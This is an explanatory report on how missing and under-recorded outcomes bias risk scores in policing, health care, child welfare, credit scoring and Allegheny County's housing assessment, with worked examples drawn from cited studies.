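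Much of the difference depends on where the offences happen. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

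Arrest is an incomplete measure of offending even when the racial gap is small. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests would greatly underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders of either race. The data also exclude unreported crimes and record most Hispanic people as white.

These findings weaken part of the Harris County estimate. If police there resemble those in the 16 states, correcting for unrecorded assaults and robberies would reduce the gap between Black and white people's scores. The evidence for a gap is stronger for tools that count drug and drink-driving arrests. In the survey used by Zilka and colleagues, Black men who reported committing these offences were more likely to have been arrested than white men who did.

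### Health spending and foster placement

Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial tool that predicted patients' future medical costs. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the US each year.

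Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The tool therefore scored Black patients too low and selected too few of them. Under-recording harmed Black patients in this case because help went to patients with high scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of illness made the selection more accurate and fairer. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used a synthetic version of the data to see what analysts could do if spending were the only outcome they had. They compared two models that predicted future costs, one with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least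 three chronic diseases the following year.

Recorded diseases are probably a better measure of need than spending, but the comparison by Zink and colleagues suggests that they also depend on access to care. A model that predicts diagnoses could therefore still underestimate the needs of people with poor access.

Child welfare agencies face a similar problem because they cannot observe maltreatment directly. The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool predicted both new hotline referrals and foster placements. According to *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023), new referrals did not correlate strongly with serious abuse or neglect and reflected the racial bias of the people who made them. As a result, the model over-represented Black children. The second version predicted only foster placements, which usually require a court order.

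Placement is stronger evidence of danger than a phone call, but it also reflects the decisions of investigators and judges. Baron and colleagues found that investigators in Michigan placed Black children more often than white children in equal danger. If investigators elsewhere do the same, a model trained on placements will give Black children higher scores for the same danger. Placement also misses children whom nobody investigates. If a hotline worker screens out a report and nobody calls again, a child who is being abused will probably appear in the data as safe.

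### Outcomes recorded somewhere else

A hospital that predicts readmissions usually has records of only its own readmissions, so a patient who is readmitted elsewhere is counted as not readmitted. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* cites research in which a single US record system captured less than 30% of patients' health care information. The same problem affects outcomes that count only care paid for by Medicaid, as in Allegheny's housing model.

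*Observability and its impact on differential bias for clinical prediction models* (Yan, Pencina and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorded outcome as the result of two stages. The patient either has the event or does not, and if the event occurs, the hospital either records it or misses it. If a trait such as distance from the hospital affects only the second stage, adding it to the model trains the model to predict which events the hospital will record.

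The study is also a chapter of Yan's dissertation, *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), which includes a simulation of two groups with the same true risk. The hospital recorded nearly all events in one group and about 27% in the other. A model that ignored group membership underestimated true risk equally in both groups. A model that included it was almost exactly right for the first group but greatly underestimated risk for the second. Measured against recorded events, however, the calibration gap between the groups was 37 percentage points for the model that ignored group membership and almost zero for the model that included it, so the model with unequal error scored better on the standard check.

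The better choice partly depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If it offers follow-up care to a fixed number of patients, underestimating both groups equally does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. If it offers care to everyone above a fixed score, it would miss patients in both groups.

Analysts should include a trait in the model if it affects only the true risk. If the trait also affects how the outcome is recorded, Yan and colleagues found no simple rule. In their simulations, it was generally better to leave the trait out when the group at higher risk also had worse records.

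The researchers also modeled readmissions within 30 days at a real hospital. When they added whether patients lived in the hospital's county, the calibration gap between local and non-local patients fell from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. They consider this improvement misleading because they assume that living nearby affects only where patients return for care. But distance may also affect patients' health, for example by making check-ups harder to attend, and they cannot rule that out from the hospital's records.

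Outside data can help. Yan's dissertation proposes a way to estimate the share of events that a hospital records, using insurance claims that cover care at every hospital. Analysts first give more weight to the people in the claims data who most resemble the hospital's patients. They then calculate

share recorded = rate in the hospital's records ÷ weighted rate in the claims

If the hospital records readmissions for 15% of its patients and the weighted claims show 25%, its records capture 60% of readmissions. Repeating the calculation for each group shows whose outcomes are missing most often. Analysts do not need to link individual patients' records across the two sources, so they avoid linkage errors. But the method assumes that patients with the same recorded traits have the same true risk in both sources, and claims data exclude people without insurance. Yan applied the method to readmissions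 among patients with kidney failure.

Outcomes can also be missing because too little time has passed. A hospital cannot yet know whether a patient it treated last month will survive the year. Waiting for complete outcomes leaves the training data out of date, so Yan's dissertation also proposes training a model on earlier patients, whose outcomes are complete, and adapting it to recent patients, whose outcomes are only partly known.

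### Cases removed by earlier decisions

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. People refused a loan or release have no outcome on file, and sometimes no record at all. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) shows how these gaps can distort comparisons between groups.

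Suppose each of two groups has 200 defendants who would commit no offence if released, and a new tool flags 60 of them in each group. The actual false positive rate is 30% in both. In group A, judges had already detained 50 of the 60 flagged defendants and 10 of the other 140. The court therefore has outcomes for only 10 flagged defendants and 130 others, and the measured false positive rate is about 7%. In group B, judges released everyone, so the measured rate is 30%. The tool's false positive rate therefore appears to be about four times as high for group B, although the actual rates are equal.

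More data of the same kind will not correct this. Goel and colleagues prove that group error rates calculated from such data are inconsistent, meaning they do not approach the true rates as the number of cases grows. The calculated rates would be correct only if, among people with the same group and outcome, the tool's predictions were unrelated to the earlier decisions. That is unlikely when the tool uses many of the same facts that judges consider.

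Analysts can sometimes still learn how inputs relate to outcomes, depending on how the earlier decisions were made. If a bank's software used only recorded inputs and the bank approved some applicants of every kind, analysts can learn the relationship from the approved loans. But if a judge also considered something outside the data that affects reoffending, such as whether the defendant's family came to court, analysts cannot learn the relationship from the defendants who were released.

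Corrections for unfairness can fail for the same reason. Goel and colleagues trained models on COMPAS data with missing cases and used an existing method to equalise error rates between groups. In one test, the gap in false positive rates was 0.2 percentage points in the training data but 6.1 points in the test data. In another, the gap in false negative rates rose from 0.6 to 9.9 points. Agencies therefore need information about the people they previously turned away or detained if they want to know how a tool would treat everyone who comes before them.

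## Credit scores for people with short credit histories

When a bank refuses an applicant a loan, her credit file lacks the repayment history the loan would have added, so the next lender has less information about her.

### What a credit file holds

A credit file is a record of a person's borrowing that a credit bureau compiles from lenders' reports. Software turns the file into a score, in the US usually a FICO Score or a VantageScore. Unlike most scores discussed so far, a credit score is higher when the risk is lower. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) reports that the scores depend on payment history, which accounts for 35% to 40%, and on amounts owed, the age of the accounts, the mix of loan types and recent credit. Rent rarely appears in the file because it is not a debt, but unpaid rent can appear once a landlord passes it to a collection agency. A renter's file may therefore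 include a year of missed rent but none of the years when the renter paid.

A FICO Score requires an account at least six months old and some activity in the past six months, while a VantageScore requires only one month of history. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) gives the current figures from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, on adults without a credit score. In December 2020, 2.7% of adults (7.0 million people) had no credit record. Another 9.8% (about 25 million people) had a record but no score. The record was stale (no recent activity) for 5.9% of adults and held too little information for 3.9%. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives the same totals.

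These figures replace a widely cited estimate that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010; the corrected figure is 5.8%. The older data omitted people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of these people still had no score, so the correction lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 only from 19% to 18%. Kambara also had to allow for linkage errors, because some people have a second, fragmentary file that the bureau has not matched to their main one. The new estimates have no breakdown by race or income yet.

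Many more people have a score that rests on a thin file. Suppose half of all borrowers are careful and miss 1% of their payments, and the other half are careless and miss 5%. The table shows the chance that a borrower is careless, given the file:

| Payments on file | None missed | One missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38% | 76% |
| 120 | 0.7% | 3.6% |

A lender can be nearly sure that a borrower with a record of 120 payments is careful, even if the borrower missed one. If the record covers only 12 payments, the lender remains in doubt whether or not the borrower missed one, and a single missed payment doubles the estimated chance that the borrower is careless.

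### Measuring the noise

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested whether credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They took 2009–2017 credit files on 50 million people from the bureau TransUnion and linked them to property deeds, data on lenders and a marketing dataset. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods, and put all minorities in one group. Their low-income group was the poorest quarter of applicants by the bureau's estimate of income.

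Blattner and Nelson also needed outcomes for rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to default on. Most had other debts, so the researchers used a proxy: whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. The proxy is only moderately good. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. But only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage also fell behind on other debts.

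The AUC of VantageScore 3.0 was 80.5% for minority applicants and 86.3% for others, a relative difference of 7%. It was 78.7% for low-income applicants and 86.8% for others, a relative difference of 9%. The odds of default also fell less steeply with score for minority applicants, which is the effect that noise has in theory. Each extra point was associated with a fall of about 1.5% in the odds of default for non-minority applicants, but only 1.0% for minority applicants.

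### Why better models did not close the gap

A score can be noisy because the model suits the majority better or because the files contain too little information. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson built their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 facts from each credit file. In one test they fitted a separate model for each group, and in another they gave the groups equal weight. The table shows how many percentage points lower the AUC was for each disadvantaged group than for other applicants. The last three rows use XGBoost, a common machine learning method.

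| Model | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| One model for everyone | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Separate model for each group | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 4.6 | 7.6 |

Separate models for each group did not help, apparently because the same file meant much the same thing in each group. The models relied on similar facts in similar ways. A simple model with 35 inputs had much the same gap as a complex one, although it was worse at identifying the groups. This is evidence against the other explanation, that separate models added nothing because the complex model could already identify the groups. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the main problem is the data.

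That conclusion concerns the gap between groups, not overall accuracy. The pooled XGBoost model had an AUC of 84.0% for minority applicants, higher than VantageScore's 82.9% for everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, likewise found that a machine learning model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and that this improved these groups' standing. A better model can therefore help people with thin files even if it helps other people about as much.

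Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants by how much credit history their files contained, their past defaults and whether they had ever had a mortgage, to see what was wrong with the data. VantageScore's AUC was 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with 10 to 14. Differences in these characteristics explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

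Thin files are only part of that explanation. Blattner and Nelson call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. About 43% of minority applicants had a thin file, compared with 30% of other applicants, but almost all of the difference came from thin files that also showed a severe default. Past defaults also make future repayment harder to predict, and collecting more records would not remove them.

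The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no default on file. Some may have borrowed from payday lenders, which often do not report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan data did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the noise would remain even if their credit files were complete.

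### A simulated mortgage market

To estimate what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that sees two signals about each applicant: the credit score, and everything else it knows, such as the applicant's other debts relative to income. Each signal equals the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. The lender combines them as

estimate = (h₁ × score + h₂ × other signal + h₀ × group average) ÷ (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

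where h₁ and h₂ are the precision of the two signals, meaning one divided by the variance of the noise, and h₀ is one divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. Like the employer in Phelps's model, the lender leans more on the group average when the signals are noisier. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

The researchers inferred the precision partly from how US banks change their lending before regulatory examinations. Regulators periodically examine how much banks lend in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. A bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected these extra borrowers. If the bank's information were worthless, they would default no more often than its other customers, so the difference between the two default rates helps to show how much the bank knows.

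In the fitted model, the standard deviation of score noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The model implied an AUC 5% lower for minority applicants and 10% lower for low-income applicants, close to the measured 7% and 9%. Blattner and Nelson then made the scores as precise for each disadvantaged group as for other applicants. A rejection is wrongful here if the lender would have approved the applicant had it known her true risk, and an approval is wrongful if the lender would have rejected her.

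| | Minority, actual scores | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual scores | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap from other applicants (points) | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Wrongful share of rejections | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongful share of approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Blattner and Nelson summarise this as cutting disparities in approval and misallocated credit by about half. That is true for minority applicants, whose approval gap fell by 47% and whose excess of wrongful rejections also halved, but not for low-income applicants. More precise scores identified bad risks as well as good ones among low-income applicants, so approvals hardly rose, and wrongful rejections made up a larger share of the total. The estimates for this group are also less reliable because the examinations had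 a weaker effect on lending to it.

The result for minority applicants assumes that creditworthiness and noise follow normal distributions, that competition leaves lenders with no profit, and that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and allow for it. In practice, lenders can see that a file is thin, but US law bars them from using race in a credit model. The result also assumes that lenders cannot charge riskier borrowers more, so a noisy score can lead to a denied loan but not to a higher interest rate. The estimates come from refinancing, where applicants already have a mortgage, and may not apply to first-time buyers with the thinnest files. The simulation makes scores more precise without specifying what data would achieve this, so the estimate of half is better read as a measure of the noise's effect than as a forecast for any particular reform.

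### Why uncertainty affects groups differently

Equally complete and accurate credit files would not make error rates equal if one group repays less often on average. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that get one. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertainty tends to lower both rates for the group with the lower average repayment rate. This can happen even when the model ignores group membership, because inputs such as income and debt reflect the difference between the groups.

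The reason is the same pull towards the group average. In Reich's model,

expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability to repay

where γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the share of the variation in ability that the data captures. Suppose ability averages 0 in group H and −1 in group L, everyone above 0 would repay, and γ is 0.5 in both groups. A borrower with an ability of 1 then has an expected score of 0.5 in group H but 0 in group L. With Reich's illustrative variances and a cut-off of 1, the error rates are:

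| | Group H | Group L | Group L if γ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 29% | 9% | 23% |
| Would-be defaulters approved | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The model resembles the older theories of statistical discrimination, but Reich also proves a theorem that does not require normal distributions. For group L's true positive rate to match group H's, at least one of two conditions must hold. Either group L makes up a larger share of approvals than of good borrowers, or the decisions are more accurate for group L. "More accurate" means that its approved applicants repay at least as often as group H's, and its rejected applicants would default more often. Part of the proof follows from the identity

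true positive rate = share of approved applicants who repay × approval rate ÷ repayment rate

If group L gets no more than its share of approvals, the last two terms together are no larger for group L than for group H. Group L's true positive rate can then match group H's only if its approved applicants repay at least as often as group H's do.

Greater accuracy cannot equalise both error rates, though. In the example, better data raised group L's true positive rate but lowered its false positive rate further below group H's. Reich proves that group L can match or exceed group H on both rates only if it receives more than its share of approvals. The gap in false positive rates may not matter much in lending, since few people would demand that defaulters have an equal chance of a loan. If a positive decision meant an investigation instead of a loan, the lower rates would favour group L.

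Reich proposes "affirmative information", which means gathering more data about the group with the lower average instead of lowering its cut-off. She tested this on data from a US census survey by predicting whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the rest. The basic model used only assets, debt and income. Reich then added many more survey answers about the less-educated group, including their food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

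Lowering the cut-off for the less-educated group initially raised its true positive rate more than the extra data did. But a profit-seeking lender would respond by raising its cut-offs overall, which would deny loans to some good borrowers in the other group. After that response, the extra data gave both groups higher true positive rates than the lower cut-off did, except where defaults cost the lender little. In that case the cut-off is low, and more precise scores can move more people below it than above it. Collecting the data also costs money, and questions about food and family intrude on people's privacy.

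### Adding rent payments

Landlords and tenants can now report rent to the credit bureaus, and newer scoring models count it. Toh cites a TransUnion survey in which 13% of renters had their rent reported in 2025. She used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to estimate who would gain:

| Share of US renters | Likely credit score | Behind on rent | Likely effect of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | Low or none | No | Large gain |
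| 17% | Low or none | Yes | Modest gain, or a loss if landlords report late payments |
| 37% | High | No | Little change |
| 3.5% | High | Yes | Little change, or some loss |

Renters who had trouble getting mainstream credit had more to gain and more to lose than other renters. About 48% of them were in the first row and 31% in the second, compared with 40% and 9% of the others.

The 43% is an upper limit. The survey did not include credit files, so Toh assumed that people who reported a low score, or did not know their score, had a thin file. Some of these people will instead have a long record of missed payments, and the mortgage data suggests that this is common.

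GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025) describes a randomised trial by the Urban Institute, a US think tank. Tenants chose to take part, and landlords reported only on-time payments. Reporting began immediately for one group and four months later for the other. According to NLIHC, a US housing advocacy group, reporting helped tenants with low or no scores reach scores above 601. This is good evidence that reporting raises scores, at least among volunteers, but it does not show that the new scores predict default better or that the tenants went on to get loans. Toh notes that many participants in existing studies still had subprime scores after reporting.

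Reporting only on-time payments also creates a new form of under-reporting, since a late payment leaves no entry. This protects tenants who fall behind, but it gives lenders less information than full reporting, which would lower some scores, particularly among people who already struggle to get credit. Toh favours on-time reporting as a way to widen access. She also points to a risk discussed in the National Consumer Law Center's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022). Landlords check credit reports too, and may turn away tenants with past arrears. Even when the bureaus receive only on-time payments, a landlord might infer the late ones from gaps in the record.

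Rent data helps a mortgage applicant only if the lender's scoring model counts it. PYMNTS's *TransUnion Says More Rent Payments Being Reported to Credit Reporting Agencies* reports that a federal order in July 2025 required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back many US mortgages, to accept VantageScore 4.0, a model that can include rent. A year later, the model's use was still in a pilot phase, according to Ellman (2026).

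### Adding bank-account data

Bank accounts show income, savings and regular bills, even for people who have never borrowed. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, combined account data with credit files and tested models on loans opened in 2018 and 2019. Adding account data to a standard model raised its AUC from 86.5% to 86.8% and, at a strict cut-off of 3% predicted default risk, raised approvals from 65.2% to 65.7%. Switching to machine learning without new data did more, raising the AUC by 1.8 percentage points and approvals by 2.5. Making both changes gave the best predictions for every racial, income and credit-history group in the study.

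These small gains are weak evidence about people with thin files, because the sample contained few of them and was skewed towards people with good scores and higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran expect that account data would help more where the credit file is nearly empty. That seems likely, but they could not test it with their data. The banks JP Morgan Chase and Capital One funded the study.

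## Housing assessment in Allegheny County: missing client records and a substitute survey

Since August 2020, Allegheny County staff have used the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) to rank homeless people who apply for housing. The AHA turns county service records into a score from 1 to 10, and people with high scores get help. Someone with missing records can therefore score too low to get housing. When records are missing, the county asks applicants questions instead, much as a lender can look at rent payments or bank records when a credit file is almost empty.

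### Why the county gave up its interview

US agencies that receive federal money for homelessness services must assess applicants' needs and rank the applicants. Until 2020, Allegheny County did this with the country's most common tool, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The VI-SPDAT is an interview of up to 45 minutes that includes questions about drug use, self-harm and exchanging sex for money. Its vendor set the weight of each answer and published little about how it chose the weights.

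The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) gives the reasons for the change. The centre, part of Auckland University of Technology, built the AHA for the county. In 2019, more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed, but only about 800 places became available. The interview was a poor way to choose among them, with an AUC between 57% and 59% for psychiatric hospital stays, jail bookings and frequent emergency room visits. Many people with jail stays in county records told the interviewer that they had not been in jail, and early evidence suggested that these answers were not random.

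Black clients also tended to score lower. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found that Black single adults averaged 7.5 on the interview's 16-point scale and white single adults 8.4. Black and white clients with the same score had about the same chance of a housing place. But Black clients were less likely to get one overall (14.5%, compared with 17.6% of white clients), partly because of their lower scores.

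### How the records become a score

The original AHA estimated each client's chance of the same three harms over the next twelve months. These harms are proxies, because no database records the damage that homelessness does. The inputs came from jail, court, child welfare, shelter, public housing and health care records. The health records leave out privately insured care, but more than 90% of people in the homelessness system were on Medicaid or uninsured, so this omission should cause fewer gaps for them than for the county as a whole.

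A separate model for each harm gives the client a score from 1 to 20, which the software converts to points. A score of 20 earns 5 points, 18–19 earns 4, 15–17 earns 3, 10–14 earns 2 and 5–9 earns 1. The software adds up the points and sorts the totals into ten groups of about equal size.

Suppose a woman scores 20 for a psychiatric stay, 18 for emergency visits and 10 for jail, which gives her 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 points. If her hospital records are missing and her first two scores fall to 9 and 12, she gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points. Single people with a final score of 10 are the most likely to get housing, so even a much smaller drop could keep her from getting a place.

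The centre knew that service use is an imperfect sign of harm. Someone without transport, for example, may be very ill but seldom reach an emergency room. It therefore compared the scores with death records, which do not depend on whether a person uses services. The top tenth of scorers on each of the three models were 1.8 to 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else. Scores from a fourth model, which predicted addiction service use, had no clear link with deaths. The centre dropped that model, partly because people who enter treatment have a problem but are also getting help with it.

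### The data quality flag and the survey

Some applicants have too little history in the county for a useful score. To identify them, the software checks how long the county has had an identification number for the person. The data quality flag is 1 if the number has existed for at least 90 days and 0 if it has not. A household with several adults gets the average of their flags. Staff must use a substitute survey if

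- the flag is below 1,
- the client moved to the county within the last 90 days,
- the client has not lived in the county consistently, or
- the client is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services.

Staff sometimes use the survey in other cases too, and must always record why they used it. The software still produces a score from the records, and the higher of the two scores counts.

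The flag measures how long a person has had an ID in the database, which is only a rough guide to how complete their file is. A man who spent one night in a shelter two years ago has a flag of 1. Dana Reyes would also have a flag of 1, although her nine days in a private ward are missing from her file. The last two conditions cover some people who have an old ID but whose history is elsewhere, if they tell staff about it.

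To build the survey, the centre took old VI-SPDAT answers from 5,059 assessments and removed 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive. It then fitted models that use the remaining answers to predict the three harms. These models had AUCs of 72% to 79% on people left out of the fitting, which is 3 to 11 points lower than the models based on records but far higher than the original interview's 57% to 59%. The new models used answers from the same interviews, so much of the VI-SPDAT's weakness seems to have been in how it weighted the answers.

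### Who took the survey and who got a place

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about a third of them from after the AHA's launch. They counted a client as having a place once a housing provider enrolled the client, which does not guarantee that the person moved in. After the launch, the two groups compared as follows:

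| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average data quality flag | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Took the survey | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Average survey score | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Got a place, among those who took the survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |
| Got a place, among all clients | 19.5% | 23.3% |

White clients had thinner records than Black clients in this setting. Judging by the flags, about 18% of white clients had a new identification number, compared with 9% of Black clients. Staff most often recorded that white clients had not lived in the county consistently, had a low flag or had used few services.

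Thin records were also more common than the county had planned for. The centre expected them in fewer than 10% of cases, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) still puts the figure at about 5%. In the study, about 13% of clients had a flag of 0 and 18% took the survey.

The published totals imply that about 20% of Black clients and 21% of white clients scored from records alone got places, so most of the overall gap of 3.8 percentage points came from people who took the survey. Before the launch, the centre simulated how the AHA would distribute 415 places for single people and found that 203 would go to Black clients, compared with 127 under the VI-SPDAT. This forecast was too hopeful, which may be partly because the simulation scored people from their records. After the launch, Black clients got more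 places than before, but so did white clients, and Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the gap had narrowed. The pandemic changed both housing policy and the people seeking help during the same period, so the researchers could not isolate the AHA's effect.

### Why the survey may not be to blame

Only 399 people in the study took the survey, and the Black and white clients among them may have differed in other ways that matter for housing. Federal rules give priority to people who are chronically homeless, meaning they have a disability and have been homeless for a total of at least a year. In the full sample after the launch, 38.6% of white clients and 35.4% of Black clients were chronically homeless. White clients were also more likely to report a disability, though less likely to be veterans.

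Cheng and colleagues used regressions to allow for such differences. Among people who took the survey, a Black client's odds of getting a place were about 55% lower than a white client's before any adjustment. After they controlled for the final score, the flag, age, gender, eligibility and the date, the odds were still about 48% lower, with a margin of error from 75% lower to 9% higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. It lost significance mainly because the estimate became less precise, so the adjustment did not account for the gap. The evidence is too weak to show whether the survey contributed to it.

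White clients averaged a point more than Black clients on the survey, much as they had on the VI-SPDAT, which supplied the survey's questions. This gap is one reason for suspicion, because both tools would underestimate Black clients' risk if those clients are less willing to tell a county worker about their past. But the white clients who took the survey may have had greater needs, and the study has no independent measure of need to test this.

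(The researchers were not outsiders. One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the AHA's development, another had advised on its methods, and a third had worked part-time as an intern for the county. The county could comment on the paper before publication but could not block it.)

### What happens when the higher score counts

Among people who took the survey, survey scores and scores from the records were effectively uncorrelated (−0.02). If both measured risk well, people with a high score on one would tend to have a high score on the other. A mismatch is unsurprising for people whose history is in another county, because the records contain little about them. Staff may also have chosen the survey when a score from the records looked wrong, which would weaken the correlation further.

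When two scores are unrelated, taking the higher one raises a person's chance of a high final score. Suppose both scores were random, with every value from 1 to 10 equally likely. Someone with one score would have a 10% chance of getting a 10, while someone with two would have a 19% chance. The average final score would rise from 5.5 to 7.15.

The rule makes sense for a newcomer whose first score is too low because of missing records. But it also gives a second chance to people whose first score was right, and white clients got that second chance about twice as often. Cheng and colleagues looked only at who got housing places. To test whether the rule overcorrects, researchers would need to follow people with the same final score and compare how often those with and without a survey came to harm.

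The survey also did not fully offset the disadvantage of having thin records. Among clients who took it, those with a flag of 1 had about twice the odds of getting a place as those with a flag of 0 and the same final score, after the other adjustments. Newcomers may be harder to find when a place comes up, and staff remove people from the waiting list if they cannot reach them for 45 days, unless those people are in a shelter or in contact with outreach workers.

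### What clients and an outside reviewer had asked for

The county had heard concerns about incomplete records before the launch. Allegheny County DHS's *Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) describes five discussions with 29 shelter residents. They generally preferred the new process to the long interview, which some found upsetting, but they wanted the records to be accurate and current and wanted to check their own. One woman who had recently moved from another state pointed out that the county might have no data on her. Another participant said that people go to hospital for different reasons, including a need for shelter.

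The county offered the survey as its solution for newcomers. Clients can also check their records and report mistakes through an online portal, and staff can discuss a case with colleagues if the score does not fit what the client has told them. Clients with enough data cannot opt out of being scored. The county argues that the AHA predicts harm better than the interview did and spares people painful questions.

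The county also hired the consultancy Eticas to review the tool. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) found no large racial disadvantage beyond what they attributed to underlying differences between the groups. Their standard for "large" was fairly tolerant, since they mention gaps of 15% to 25% between racial groups in how often the model missed people at risk. They also found that the model was slightly more likely to miss women than men, and that it might be missing single veterans.

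Castillo and colleagues warned that people who fear public services, or do not know about them, would get the wrong scores. They could not tell how many from their own tests, because those tests measured errors against recorded harms.

They advised the county to rebuild the model at least once a year. In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed to rebuild it after one year and promised to monitor errors for women and single veterans. The county updated the model in November 2020, using data from January 2017 to September 2019, but then kept that version for almost five years.

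### The 2025 update

The new version of the assessment went into use in August 2025, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*. By then, the previous version's newest training data were nearly six years old. The department explained the changes in *Allegheny Housing Assessment* in January 2026. The models are now trained on 18,008 assessments from between January 2016 and June 2024.

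The county had been housing many of the people with the highest scores, so the analysts could not add recent data without adjusting for this. If housing keeps people out of hospital and jail, a model trained on the outcomes of housed people would associate their troubled histories with low risk. The analysts therefore trained the models only on people who did not get housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who did. For example, if 100 applicants have the same score and priority status and 40 get housing, each of the other 60 counts as 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 people, so that together they represent all 100.

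This works only if the 60 have the same underlying risk as the 40. The analysts estimated each person's chance of housing from the year, the scores, the caseworker, and whether the person was chronically homeless or in a priority group. But people also miss out because staff cannot find them, or they are in hospital or jail when a place comes up. If these people face greater risks than those who got housing, the weighted models will overestimate the risk of people with high scores.

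The second change is that the models for psychiatric stays and emergency visits are now trained only on the 13,673 assessments of people who were on Medicaid that year. The county has no record of these outcomes for other people, so training on everyone would count their hospital stays as zeros. This corrects the outcome data, but applicants without Medicaid can still have false zeros in the health histories that the models use as inputs.

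The county was reassured that the Medicaid group resembled the full group. The resemblance held for Black and white clients, with 82% and 79% of their assessments included. But only 11% of assessments were included where the client's race was "other" or missing, so the two models were trained on very little data about those clients.

Missing outcome data may also have made the old models look better than they were. In the centre's 2020 test, the AHA had an AUC of 83% for psychiatric stays and 79% for frequent emergency visits. The county's new figures for the version it replaced are 66% and 68%, while the AUC for jail hardly changed. Older training data could explain part of the drop. But the 2020 test also included people without Medicaid, whose files could not show treatment before or after the assessment. The model would have given many of them low scores, and the test would have counted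 those scores as correct.

### Adding homelessness as an outcome

The largest change is a fourth model, which supplies half of the total points and predicts whether a person will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach workers within a year. The county reasons that its housing programmes almost eliminate future homelessness, so people who would otherwise stay homeless have the most to gain. The old AHA was barely better than chance at identifying them, with an AUC of 54%, while the new one has an AUC of 68%. Among people scoring 8 to 10, the share who were later homeless by this measure rose from 41% to 56%.

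In 2020 the Centre for Social Data Analytics had tried similar outcomes and rejected them. About 85% of people who did not get long-term housing had no further recorded contact with shelters, outreach or the county's housing intake within a year, and the centre could not tell how many of them had found a home. The people its trial models ranked highest were no more likely to die than others. The centre concluded that the people whose records show the longest homelessness are probably not those at greatest risk of actual homelessness.

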